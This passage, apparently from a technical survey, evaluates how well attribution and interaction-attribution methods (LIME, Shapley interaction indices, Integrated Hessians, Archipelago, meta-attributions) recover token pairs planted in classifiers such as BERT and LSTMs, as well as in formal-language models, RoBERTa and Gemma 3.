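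On Toxicity's context pairs in BERT, going from 1,000 to 3,000 copies raised precision only from .58 to .59, and the mean rank went from 78 to 77. The increase in copies should reduce the noise by about 40%, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If noise caused most of the remaining misses on pairs, this should have removed a good part of them.

Under the simplified model, if the weighted sum is typically off from the classifier's output by .3 on each copy, a coefficient in a 240-token review would have a standard error of about .02 with 1,000 copies and .01 with 3,000. Noise of this size could reorder tokens with similar scores, but it would seldom close a gap as large as the .125 between the sentiment word and the pair in the numerical example.

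The theorem requires too many copies to be a practical guide to how many are enough. The number grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/ν²), and at the default width the exponential alone has 70 digits. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports a more encouraging experiment. It derives the final values for a small attention-based classifier and compares them with five runs of LIME, at default settings, on a negative review of 99 tokens. The runs stayed close to the predicted values.

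Most of the remaining error on pairs therefore looks like bias, but this doesn't hold for every configuration. When LIME deletes tokens instead of replacing them with UNK, its precision on BERT's single Toxicity token is .59 with 100 copies, .88 with 1,000 and .94 with 3,000, so more copies might still help there. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of .01 or .02 mean little.

### UNK, [MASK] or deletion

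LIME has to put something in the place of a removed token, or close the gap. Bastings and colleagues compared UNK with deletion in both networks, and also tried [MASK] in BERT. These are the precisions with 3,000 copies:

| Classifier and replacement | SST2: single | SST2: context | SST2: ordered | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: ordered | Toxicity: single | Toxicity: context | Toxicity: ordered | Average |
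|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, UNK | .98 | .88 | .77 | .99 | .77 | .71 | 1.0 | .59 | .78 | .83 |
| BERT, [MASK] | .98 | .62 | .78 | .93 | .76 | .67 | .99 | .58 | .70 | .78 |
| BERT, deletion | .94 | .63 | .65 | 1.0 | .78 | .74 | .94 | .59 | .58 | .76 |
| LSTM, UNK | 1.0 | .84 | .85 | 1.0 | .66 | .80 | 1.0 | .85 | .66 | .85 |
| LSTM, deletion | 1.0 | .72 | .77 | .99 | .73 | .77 | 1.0 | .96 | .70 | .85 |

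UNK does better than [MASK] on BERT in seven of the nine cases, even though BERT first learned from huge amounts of text with [MASK] in it. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the later training on the classification task matters more. [MASK] does not occur in that training, but UNK does, because some words are unknown and because the training procedure randomly replaces words with it. The classifier has therefore had a chance to learn that UNK carries no information about the label.

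The hypothesis is plausible, but these results support it only weakly. More than half of UNK's total advantage comes from SST2's context pairs, where the precisions are .88 and .62. On most of the other test sets, the two precisions differ by .04 or less. A direct test would be to train BERT on texts with random [MASK] tokens and see whether the difference disappears.

Bastings and colleagues also report that deletion gives worse precision on average than masking. With 3,000 copies, this is true for BERT, but the two averages are practically equal for the LSTM. Deletion was better on both kinds of pair in the Toxicity data and worse on both in SST2. Deletion shortens the text and moves the remaining tokens closer together, whereas masking with UNK preserves every position.

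In the fallback calculation, the replacement affects g. Suppose a text full of UNK tokens makes the classifier lean heavily towards "negative", so that g is .9 when the planted label is negative and .1 when it is positive. Each token in the pair then has a coefficient of .05 in the negative texts and .45 in the positive ones. The pair is therefore much easier to overlook in the negative texts, even though the classifier applies the same rule to both kinds of text.

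### When the removal method changes the verdict

Researchers who have no planted tokens often use perturbation to judge explanations as well as to produce them. They remove tokens according to the explanation and see how the output changes. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested how much the result depends on the removal method.

Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens with the highest salience scores and removed the rest in one of two ways. Deletion closed the gaps, while retrieval infill filled them with tokens from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words typical of a label. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the original prediction than the explanation's tokens do, so a useless explanation should score about 50%. They count a win rate above 55% as evidence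 of faithfulness.

They applied this test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples from each of four English datasets. For salience scores based on attention weights, switching from deletion to infill moved the win rate across the 55% threshold in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
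| Llama 3.2, inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference (no change) | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The most extreme case went from one of the best results in the study to worse than random. Four of the five changes were in the same direction. The exception was on IMDB, where infill gave higher win rates than deletion for most models. Basu and Chakraborty think that deleting four fifths of a long review damages it so badly that the output means little, while infill at least preserves its length.

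Placeholders did even worse. In a small test with 100 SST-2 examples on GPT-2, attention scores had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion, 12.9% with UNK and 13.4% with padding. UNK is the best of the three replacements for LIME on BERT, but it apparently disrupts a model that generates text from left to right. A developer who switched from BERT to GPT-2 and kept using UNK would mostly be measuring that disruption.

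Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two removal methods and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence than finding a planted token, because both methods could be wrong in the same way. Their test is also too coarse to show whether a method finds pairs. In a text of 20 tokens, the top 20% is four tokens, and an explanation that includes only one member of a pair in those four could still beat most random sets.

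On BERT, LIME had the highest score of four methods on SST-2, but on IMDB it preserved much less of the prediction than plain gradients did. It never beat the random sets there by a statistically significant margin, while gradients did in 57.4% of the reviews. LIME finds a single planted token in IMDB reviews 99% of the time, so the length of the reviews alone can't explain its poor results. It probably has more trouble when the evidence is spread over many words, as it is in most real reviews.

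### How much text remains

The share of tokens kept in the text can also distort comparisons between salience methods, as Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The same share affected LIME's coefficients on pairs.

One test uses each token's salience score as the probability of keeping that token. It keeps a token with a score of 0.7 with probability 0.7, and otherwise replaces the token's vector with zeros. An explanation does well if the model's output changes little. However, a method can do well just by giving every token a high score, because this keeps most of the text. For IMDB reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for the Value Zeroing method to 80 for random scores.

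Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method kept the same expected share of the text. They repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and averaged the results. On the same reviews, random scores dropped from second place to last, and Value Zeroing rose from last to second. The uncorrected test had mainly ranked the methods by how much text they kept.

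The correction works less well for the reverse test, which removes the high-scoring tokens and measures how much the output changes. With a Mistral model on SST2, random scores ranked first of nine methods even when all nine removed the same expected amount. Huang and Chan note that their test still feeds the model zeroed vectors that never occur in natural text. The output may therefore change because the input is unnatural, regardless of which tokens are removed.

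## Methods that score pairs directly

Single-token scores don't show that "zeroa" and "onea" work together, so the developer has to discover it. Interaction attribution methods instead score pairs or groups of tokens. They differ in what a pair's score measures, and one of the simplest cannot distinguish two tokens that work together from a planted token paired with an irrelevant one.

### Removing the pair or keeping only the pair

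Group ablation extends leave-one-out deletion from one token to two:

group ablation score of a and b = v(all tokens) − v(all tokens except a and b)

Group ablation measures a pair's whole joint effect, which mixes the interaction with each token's separate effect. In the AND case, where the output is 1 only if both tokens are present, the pair scores 1 − 0 = 1. Two independent cues that each add 1/2 also score 1, and so do two interchangeable insults.

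This gets worse if the text also contains a third token, such as "film", that the classifier ignores. Removing "zeroa" and "film" breaks the rule as much as removing "zeroa" and "onea", so all three possible pairs score 1 and the developer can't tell from the table which pair is right.

Archipelago, a method by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, works the other way round. It keeps a group of tokens and replaces everything else with the baseline:

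Archipelago score of a group = v(only the group) − v(no tokens)

"Zeroa" and "onea" again score 1, but "zeroa" and "film" now score 0. Two independent cues would still score 1, so Archipelago first looks for pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. It merges these pairs into groups, which *H-Sets* (2026) calls "feature islands", and scores only the groups. Each token belongs to a single group, which suits one planted pair but not a verb that interacts separately with its subject and its object.

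Tsang and colleagues report that their explanations are much more interpretable than those of comparable methods, judged against standard annotation labels. Agreement with people's labels is evidence of plausibility but provides little evidence of faithfulness.

### Averaging the interaction over contexts

If T is a set of other tokens that stay in place, the interaction between a and b in that context is:

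δ(T) = v(T, a, b) − v(T, a) − v(T, b) + v(T)

The Shapley interaction index and its Shapley-Taylor variant both average δ over all possible sets T, but they weight the sets differently. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe each as a random process. For the Shapley interaction index, glue a and b into a single player, add all the players in random order, and compute δ with the tokens that arrived before the glued pair. For the Shapley-Taylor index, leave a and b separate and use the tokens that arrived before both of them. With n tokens, this gives:

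Shapley interaction index = sum over every T of [(n − |T| − 2)! × |T|! / (n − 1)!] × δ(T)

Shapley-Taylor index = (2/n) × sum over every T of δ(T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

Here C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| tokens from n − 1.

With only two tokens, T is always empty, and both indices give the AND pair a score of 1. They differ in their single-token scores. The Shapley interaction index gives each token its ordinary Shapley value of 1/2, so the scores add up to 2 although the output rises by only 1. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each token only its effect on an empty text, which is 0, so the total is 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index so that its scores add up to the change in output. They found that the Shapley interaction index could exaggerate interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs. *Faith-Shap* (2022) also treats that index's failure to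 add up as a critical caveat.

Either index can find a pair that single-token scores hide. Take the earlier example of two planted tokens and one opinion word, where the classifier falls back on the opinion word whenever the planted pair is incomplete. When the opinion word supported the planted label, the Shapley value ranked it above both planted tokens. The Shapley-Taylor scores for the same classifier are:

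| Opinion word | The two planted tokens | One planted token with the opinion word |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the planted label | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Supports the planted label | 1/3 | −1/6 |

The planted pair has the highest pair score in both rows.

Longer rules are harder to recognise. If a classifier needs all four tokens of "3 out of 10", the Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the six pairs they form 1/6 of the effect. A developer would see six weak pairs and have to guess that they belong to one rule.

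Like the Shapley value, both indices require the model's output for every subset of the text. Sampling reduces the computation, and recent methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX are designed for much longer inputs. In their experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues first used a single-token method to select high-scoring tokens, then computed interactions only among those. This shortcut brings back the original problem, because it excludes any pair containing a token that the single-token method scored low.

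### Second derivatives

Scoring pairs with gradients takes less computation. A second derivative measures how fast one token's gradient changes as another token's vector changes, and the Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. For the AND case, written as x₁x₂, the gradient for x₁ is x₂, so the second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is 1. For two independent cues, this second derivative is 0.

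Like the plain gradient, the Hessian can miss the effect of inputs where the network's output is flat. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, trained a network on exclusive-or, in which either of two inputs alone raises the output but both together cancel out. The network's output was flat around every training example, so the second derivatives there were 0 and the Hessian showed no interaction.

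Their solution, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives each token a score, and the second explains that score in terms of all the tokens. If x is the text and x′ the baseline, the result for two different tokens is:

Integrated Hessians score of a and b = (xₐ − x′ₐ)(x_b − x′_b) × average of [αβ × second derivative at x′ + αβ(x − x′)]

The average is over all values of α and β between 0 and 1. On the exclusive-or network, this averaging correctly gave a negative interaction when both inputs were on.

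In the AND case, the second derivative is 1 everywhere and the average of αβ is 1/4, so the pair scores 1/4 in each direction. Each token also gets a term of its own, equal to its integrated gradients score minus its scores with other tokens, which is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The four numbers add up to 1, as they should, but half of the effect appears to come from individual tokens, though neither token has any effect alone.

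The pair scores for the four two-token cases are:

| Method | Additive | AND | OR | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Archipelago, before detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Hessian | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Integrated Hessians, each direction | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

The methods in the last three rows distinguish all four cases. They also give a nonzero score to the OR pair, which leave-one-out deletion misses. If a review states its rating twice, they would therefore give the two ratings a negative interaction score.

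Many networks use ReLU, a function that returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist and can't be used to score pairs. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, which requires no retraining.

They also tested the method on simulated data with ten numerical features and 20 known pairwise interactions. They removed interactions in each method's ranked order, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error grew. They claim in the text that Integrated Hessians beat every other method, but in a caption they make an exception for an approximate Shapley interaction index. That index was far slower, at an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 features.

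The evidence for Integrated Hessians on text consists of examples. DistilBERT correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, and Integrated Hessians gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction. A simpler network classified the same sentence as negative, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Nobody knows the correct interaction scores for either network, though these tables look right to a person who knows what "not bad" means.

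### Strings with a known rule

Jumelet and Zuidema tested all of these methods on networks whose rule they knew. For each of three simple formal languages (sets of strings that follow a grammar), they trained networks to distinguish well-formed strings from strings with a minimal error. The networks were one-layer LSTMs with a memory of 20 numbers, and transformers gave similar results. Each network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test strings, which Jumelet and Zuidema argue is possible only if the network relies on the grammar.

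They score a method by its average relative rank. For each token in a relevant pair, they sort the other tokens by their interaction with it and record its partner's rank on a scale from 0 (last) to 1 (first). Random interaction scores would average about .5. In a string of 20 tokens, a score of .93 would put the partner a little more than one position below the top on average.

This measures pairing, which precision@k does not, but it assumes that one token in the pair is already known. Jumelet and Zuidema say that a score of 1.0 in their first language makes the relevant interaction the strongest of all, but it means only that each of the two tokens has the other as its strongest partner. Two irrelevant tokens could have a higher interaction score with each other, and a developer searching the whole table would see them first.

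In the first language, a string of a's, b's and c's is well-formed if its first two symbols are identical. "Aabcb" is correct and "cabcb" is not. The only relevant pair is the first two symbols. The columns give the baseline that replaces missing symbols:

| Method | No baseline | Zero vector | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | – | .49 | 1.00 | .53 |
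| Archipelago | – | .30 | .24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | – | .70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | – | .83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hessian | .93 | – | – | – |
| Hessian × input | .66 | – | – | – |
| Integrated Hessians | – | .81 | 1.00 | .31 |

No method reliably finds the pair with a baseline of zeros, the usual default. The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, does better than all the methods that use zeros. Several methods score perfectly with baselines sampled from real strings, but Archipelago and Integrated Hessians need opposite kinds of string.

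The arithmetic of an ideal classifier helps to explain this. For the string "aabcb" and a well-formed baseline that starts with "cc", replacing either of the first two symbols breaks the rule, but replacing both restores it, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. With a corrupted baseline that starts with "cb", replacing both still breaks the rule, so the interaction is only 1. Some baselines share a symbol with the string, which lowers the average interaction to 4/3 for well-formed baselines and 1/3 for corrupted ones if all symbols are equally likely. The Shapley indices find the pair with either kind of baseline, but a less exact method has a much weaker signal to detect when the baselines are corrupted.

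Archipelago instead measures how inserting a pair into a baseline changes the output. If the baseline is corrupted, inserting the "aa" repairs the string and raises the output from 0 to 1. But a well-formed baseline needs no repair, so the most important pair in the string scores about 0.

### Brackets and palindromes

The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])()". Each opening bracket forms a relevant pair with the bracket that closes it, possibly many symbols later. Jumelet and Zuidema corrupt a string by changing a single bracket. They tried more baselines here, including one that swaps each bracket for the other type, one that samples the missing symbols jointly, and one that samples them to fit the symbols still present.

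| Method | Zero vector | Other bracket type | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings | Joint samples | Fitted samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | .684 | 1.000 | .916 | .884 | .938 | .956 |
| Archipelago | .466 | .528 | .250 | .554 | – | – |
| Shapley interaction index | .555 | 1.000 | .921 | .895 | .923 | .989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | .583 | .999 | .876 | .820 | .952 | .991 |
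| Integrated Hessians | .591 | .837 | .723 | .665 | – | – |

The plain Hessian, which did very well on the first language, scores .413 on this one. Multiplying it by the input raises the score only to .542.

Group ablation's perfect score is surprising. Swapping both halves of a matching pair turns "()" into "[]" and leaves the string well-formed, while swapping any other two brackets breaks it. By the published formula, a matching pair should therefore have the smallest drop and rank last. Jumelet and Zuidema must have treated a small drop as a strong interaction, although they don't mention this.

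Group ablation succeeds here, whatever the sign, because the baseline lets two replaced brackets match each other. There is no such baseline for a planted pair in a text classifier. Replacing "zeroa" and "onea" with [MASK] breaks the rule, and so does replacing "zeroa" and "film".

A third language, made up of palindromes (strings whose second half mirrors the first), gave similar results. With well-formed baselines, group ablation and the Shapley interaction index scored 1.000 and the Shapley-Taylor index scored .999. Archipelago scored at most .717 and Integrated Hessians at most .693. With a zero baseline, every method scored near or below chance.

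Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to retrieve the correct interactions. This conflicts with their results for the first language, where each method is perfect with one of the baselines. The conclusion is fair for Archipelago on brackets, but rather harsh on Integrated Hessians, whose score of .837 is far above chance. Jumelet (2024) repeats the statement in his thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*.

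It is safer to conclude that neither method has a baseline that works across the three languages, and that a user who doesn't know the right answer could not tell which baseline to choose. The Shapley indices do better by this standard, scoring .989 or higher on both brackets and palindromes when the missing symbols are filled with samples that fit the remaining ones. These samples are easy to get in a tiny language, where one can list the possible strings, but in English they require a second language model.

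### Grammar in RoBERTa

Jumelet and Zuidema then moved to natural text, using a RoBERTa model trained on CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. They kept only sentences of up to 14 tokens so that they could compute the Shapley indices exactly. They also excluded sentences with words that the model splits into pieces, which left about 60% of the validation set.

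The correct pairs came from each sentence's dependency tree, in which a parser links every word except one to a parent word. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, "sugar" depends on "mixed". The average relative rank now measures how strongly each word interacts with its parent compared with how strongly it interacts with the other words.

| Method | Zero vector | Padding | Independently sampled words | Jointly sampled words |
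|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | .702 | .757 | .518 | .491 |
| Shapley interaction index | .746 | .668 | .714 | .696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | .741 | .708 | .704 | .658 |
| Integrated Hessians | .577 | .516 | – | – |

Several combinations score well above chance, but none comes close to 1. The order of the baselines is also the reverse of that on the formal languages, where the zero vector did poorly. Here it gives the two Shapley indices their best results.

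Group ablation has the highest score, .757, but it does not isolate interactions. If removing the main verb has a large effect by itself, then every pair that includes the verb has a large joint effect, and the verb ranks near the top as a partner for every other word. Verbs are also the parents of many words in a dependency tree, so group ablation could score well above .5 even if no two words interacted. Ranking the possible partners by their single-token deletion scores would show how much of the .757 comes from these separate effects, but Jumelet and Zuidema report no such comparison. The Shapley interaction index's score of .746 is better evidence that RoBERTa's interactions partly follow the grammar, because separate effects cancel out of that index.

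Syntax is a weak standard for faithfulness because RoBERTa can judge a sentence in other ways, whereas the networks for the formal languages had to use the grammar. Some CoLA sentences are unacceptable because of their meaning or a wrong word form, and even a grammatical judgement may depend on two words that are not directly linked in the tree. A low score could therefore mean that the method missed the interactions or that the model never used them.

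Two further results support this caution. For group ablation with padding, the score fell as sentences grew longer (a correlation of −.38), partly because longer sentences contain more words that compete with the parent. The score also had a correlation of only .14 with the model's acceptability prediction, so how closely the extracted structure followed the parse had little to do with that prediction.

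Jumelet and Zuidema use the term "Attribution Generalisation problem" for the uncertainty over whether a method that is faithful on a small, controlled model is also faithful on a large model of natural language. They leave open whether the results on formal languages failed to predict the RoBERTa results or whether RoBERTa relied less on dependency structure than they expected. They also warn against concluding that synthetic tests can never be predictive.

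One way to narrow the gap is to make the synthetic language more realistic. In a later chapter of his thesis, Jumelet trains language models on text from an artificial grammar with more than two million rules, which he and Zuidema derived from a large natural corpus. Planting shortcuts would be another intermediate step, since it puts a known pair into otherwise natural text. Testing the Shapley indices on the classifiers of Bastings and colleagues would show whether these indices find "contoken" where single-token methods miss it.

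### How one token changes another token's score

The methods so far explain the classifier's output, but Baniecki and colleagues explain the scores of an existing salience method. Their meta-attributions measure how the presence of token b changes the score of token a.

The calculation always keeps a in the text. It adds the other tokens in random order, reruns the salience method after each addition, and credits b with the change in a's score when b arrives. The average credit over all orders is the influence of b on a. Token a's own effect is its score when it is alone in the text, and the two kinds of number add up to the original score:

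score of a = own effect of a + sum of the influences of all other tokens on a

Suppose the underlying salience method is the Shapley value. In the AND case, "zeroa" scores 0 alone and 1/2 when "onea" is present, so its own effect is 0 and the influence of "onea" on it is 1/2. If the two tokens are independent cues, each has an own effect of 1/2 and an influence of 0 on the other. If they are interchangeable insults, each has an own effect of 1 and an influence of −1/2 on the other. The Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) in all three cases, but the decomposition distinguishes them. With Shapley values, the two influences between a pair always add up to its Shapley-Taylor index.

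The main theoretical advantage over Integrated Hessians concerns leakage, where part of an interaction is counted in the terms for individual inputs. Baniecki and colleagues demonstrate this with the function x₁ + x₁x₂². Here x₁ has an effect of its own, but x₂ matters only through the interaction x₁x₂². When both inputs are 1, the output is 2, with 1 coming from x₁ alone and 1 from the interaction.

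Integrated gradients give x₂ a score of (2/3)x₁x₂². Integrated Hessians apply the same procedure to this score. Its derivative with respect to x₂ is (4/3)x₁x₂, and averaging this along the path and multiplying by x₂ gives x₂ an own term of (4/9)x₁x₂², even though x₂ has no effect by itself. This happens because the second step varies x₂ as well as x₁. Meta-attributions avoid the problem by keeping x₂ in place while removing or restoring x₁.

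| Method | Own term of x₁ | Own term of x₂ | Influence of x₂ on x₁ | Influence of x₁ on x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 10/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 5/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Meta-attributions of integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Meta-attributions of Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Meta-attributions of gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

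The interaction is worth 1, but Integrated Hessians assign only 4/9 of it to the pair and the other 5/9 to the own terms. The first two kinds of meta-attribution assign all of it to the pair. The last row shows that meta-attributions carry over errors in the scores they decompose. Gradient × input overstates the total effect of this function, so its meta-attributions add up to the wrong total.

This matters for AttnLRP, the relevance method that Baniecki and colleagues use for language models. In their small addition network, AttnLRP gave the minus sign and the number after it scores of opposite sign. The meta-attributions show that the minus sign raises the number's score by 5.38, while the number lowers the minus sign's score by 1.95. This makes the odd scores easier to understand but does not show that AttnLRP divided the credit correctly.

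### Hand-labelled pairs in Gemma 3

Baniecki and colleagues also applied the method to Google's Gemma 3 language models, in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They wrote 21 prompts and marked two to four interacting pairs in each, such as "not" with "bad". They had each model generate an answer of up to 100 tokens and averaged the AttnLRP scores over the answer's tokens.

They then checked how many of the marked pairs ranked among the highest-scoring pairs, with cut-offs of up to 15%. A prompt of 30 tokens has 870 pairs, counting both directions, so at the 15% cut-off a marked pair could rank as low as about 130th and still count as found. To compare with single-token scores, they added the AttnLRP scores of the two tokens and took the absolute value of the sum. For meta-attributions, they took the larger of the two influences, ignoring signs.

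The comparison favours meta-attributions partly because it scores pairs for single-token methods by adding the two tokens' scores. If two tokens have scores of 5 and −5, their sum is 0 and the pair ranks last, although both tokens are important. Baniecki and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, because they think single-token methods miss pairs whose scores cancel. But a developer looking at a heatmap would notice both tokens, and adding the absolute values would have reflected this.

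Taking the larger of two influences may also improve the results by chance. The paper describes ranking each marked pair against the scores for all directed pairs. If those scores are the separate influences, random influences would place about 28% of the marked pairs in the top 15%, compared with about 15% for random single-token scores. The share is higher because each pair has two chances to rank that high.

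The labels are also a problem, because they record which words people expect to interact. One prompt asks whether a recipe with honey butter suits a vegan guest. Baniecki and colleagues highlight the interactions between "is" and "vegan" and between "honey" and "butter", but they don't mention the link between "vegan" and "honey", which the answer depends on. Nobody knows whether the model failed to use that link, used it in a way that AttnLRP misses, or combined the words in several steps.

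Baniecki and colleagues plot the results but don't claim a particular margin over single-token scores, and they found no significant differences between model sizes. They call the analysis a "qualitative showcase of a few prompts" and say that a rigorous comparison would also need to measure faithfulness. The experiment shows that token interactions can be computed for current language models, but it provides little evidence that the computed interactions are correct.

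The right answer was clearer in their test with images, where they combined four photographs into a grid and checked whether an explanation linked each word to the photograph of the matching object. For the CLIP model, which compares images with text, the gradient-based method Grad-ECLIP scored .25, the same as chance. The meta-attributions scored .84. This is some evidence that the decomposition can recover pairs that single scores miss, although a word and an image patch are easier to match than two words in a review.

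### Direction is not word order

Meta-attributions have a direction, since the influence of "onea" on "zeroa" can differ from the influence of "zeroa" on "onea". The direction describes which token's score changes when the other token is present. It doesn't depend on which token comes first in the text, so a difference between the two influences is not evidence of an ordered-pair shortcut.

In the function x₁ + x₁x₂², the two influences under integrated gradients are 1/3 and 2/3. They differ because x₂ is squared, even though the inputs have no order. Under Shapley values, the two influences are always equal, even for a classifier that depends entirely on word order.

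As with single-token scores, deleting tokens does not distinguish a classifier that has learned the ordered-pair shortcut from one that accepts the two tokens in either order. Group ablation, Archipelago, both Shapley indices and the meta-attributions of Shapley values only remove tokens, so they produce identical tables for the two classifiers.

Methods that use gradients could produce different tables for two classifiers that agree on every shortened text, because the classifiers' gradients can still differ. But the developer could not tell from a pair's score that the difference came from word order. To check that, the developer still has to swap the two tokens, which a correct pair table identifies, and run the classifier again.

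## Natural text, long inputs and current language models

A researcher who plants a pair of tokens knows what a correct explanation should contain. In natural text, nobody knows in advance which words a classifier combines. The input may also be hundreds of words long, and the classifier may be much larger than BERT.

The planted-pair results come from BERT and LSTMs. Most current language models are decoder-only, so they process text strictly from left to right. When such a model reads "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", its vector for "onea" can draw on "zeroa", but not the other way round. In BERT, each token's vector can draw on the other token. The gradient norm was the best method on BERT but did poorly on the LSTM's pairs, so its success may not carry over to decoder-only models. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the test of Bastings and colleagues on one.

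Sun describes a related test on five language models, in which the correct explanation is also known. Suppose a model would normally answer a question with "Havana", but a passage in its prompt gives the answer as "Accra". If the model answers "Accra", it almost certainly used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight that word. In a harder version, the prompt contains two passages with different answers, neither of which is the model's usual one, and the explanation has to highlight the passage that the model used.

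Widely used techniques, including gradient-based methods, were poor at showing which part of the prompt the models had used. All the methods tested were also sensitive to the length of the prompt and the position of the relevant passage. These results don't rule out the gradient norm, since the same BERT gradients gave near-perfect or poor rankings depending on how they were condensed. But they are a good reason not to assume that a method that works on BERT will work on a current language model.

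### Word pairs and phrase pairs

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases on natural text. It uses two datasets in which the classifier has to compare two pieces of text. These are SNLI, a collection of inference examples, and FEVER, which pairs a claim with evidence that may support or contradict it. The classifiers are BERT and BART, a model of similar age that has both an encoder and a decoder.

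They computed the scores in three ways, and only scored pairs with one token in each piece of text:

| Basis | Score for one token | Score for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Its Shapley value | The effect of adding one token when the other is already present, averaged over both directions |
| Attention | Attention between the token and the first token of the input | Attention between the two tokens |
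| Integrated gradients | Its integrated gradients score | A similar calculation for the attention links between the two tokens, combined over all layers |

To get phrase pairs, they treated the tokens as points in a network and the pair scores as the strengths of the links between them. A standard algorithm, Louvain, then divided the network into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Within each group, neighbouring tokens on the same side formed a phrase, and the phrase pair's score was the average of its token pairs' scores.

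These pair scores do not isolate interactions. With only two tokens in the text, the Shapley-based score is half the change in output when one token joins the other. A pair that raises the output by 1 only when both tokens are present scores 1/2, but so do two independent cues that each add 1. One such cue paired with a word that has no effect on the output still scores 1/4. Attention weights have a different problem. They describe how the network mixes its vectors but do not measure how much the output depends on the result.

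Sun and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. Comprehensiveness is how often the prediction changes when [MASK] replaces the highlighted tokens. Sufficiency is how often the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted tokens remain. A phrase pair contains more tokens than a single highlight, so they selected the same number of tokens for all three kinds of explanation.

Two datasets, two classifiers and three ways of scoring give 12 comparisons. Single tokens had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of them and token pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven, and single tokens had it in three. On FEVER, though, neither kind of pair reliably beat randomly chosen tokens on sufficiency.

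The paper is inconsistent about whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better. Its formula counts preserved predictions, so higher is better, but its graph captions say lower is better. The appendix describes the score as an average of prediction changes, so the graphs probably show the reverse of the formula and the comparison still holds.

Neither measure tests whether an explanation pairs the right tokens, even for methods designed to show pairing. Both measures reduce the explanation to a set of tokens before masking anything. If one explanation links "not" with "open" and "shop" with "closed", and another links "not" with "shop" and "open" with "closed", the two explanations get the same score.

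In another test, Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict the classifier's output from the text and the explanation. Phrase pairs helped most in nine of the 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points of F1, a measure of accuracy. Both phrases in a pair carried the same mark, so the second model could use the pairing. But phrases may also help because they keep neighbouring words together. Shuffling the marks so that each phrase had the wrong partner would show how much the pairing itself contributed.

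### Agreement with people

Sun and colleagues also compared the explanations with pairs that people marked in 3,865 SNLI examples and 3,206 FEVER examples. The table shows average precision in percent for the attention-based scores, next to the precision of random pairs of the same kind.

| Classifier and dataset | Phrase pairs | Random phrase pairs | Token pairs | Random token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
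| BERT, SNLI | 57.40 | 33.82 | 37.02 | 23.42 |
| BERT, FEVER | 28.12 | 19.33 | 10.27 | 10.23 |
| BART, SNLI | 47.33 | 28.25 | 35.17 | 13.80 |
| BART, FEVER | 20.66 | 16.76 | 2.64 | 8.64 |

On SNLI with BERT, agreement with people is 57.4% for phrase pairs and 37.0% for token pairs. However, random phrase pairs also score higher than random token pairs, by about half as much. With BART on SNLI, token pairs improve on their random baseline by 21 points and phrase pairs by 19, but phrase pairs have the larger improvement in the other three rows.

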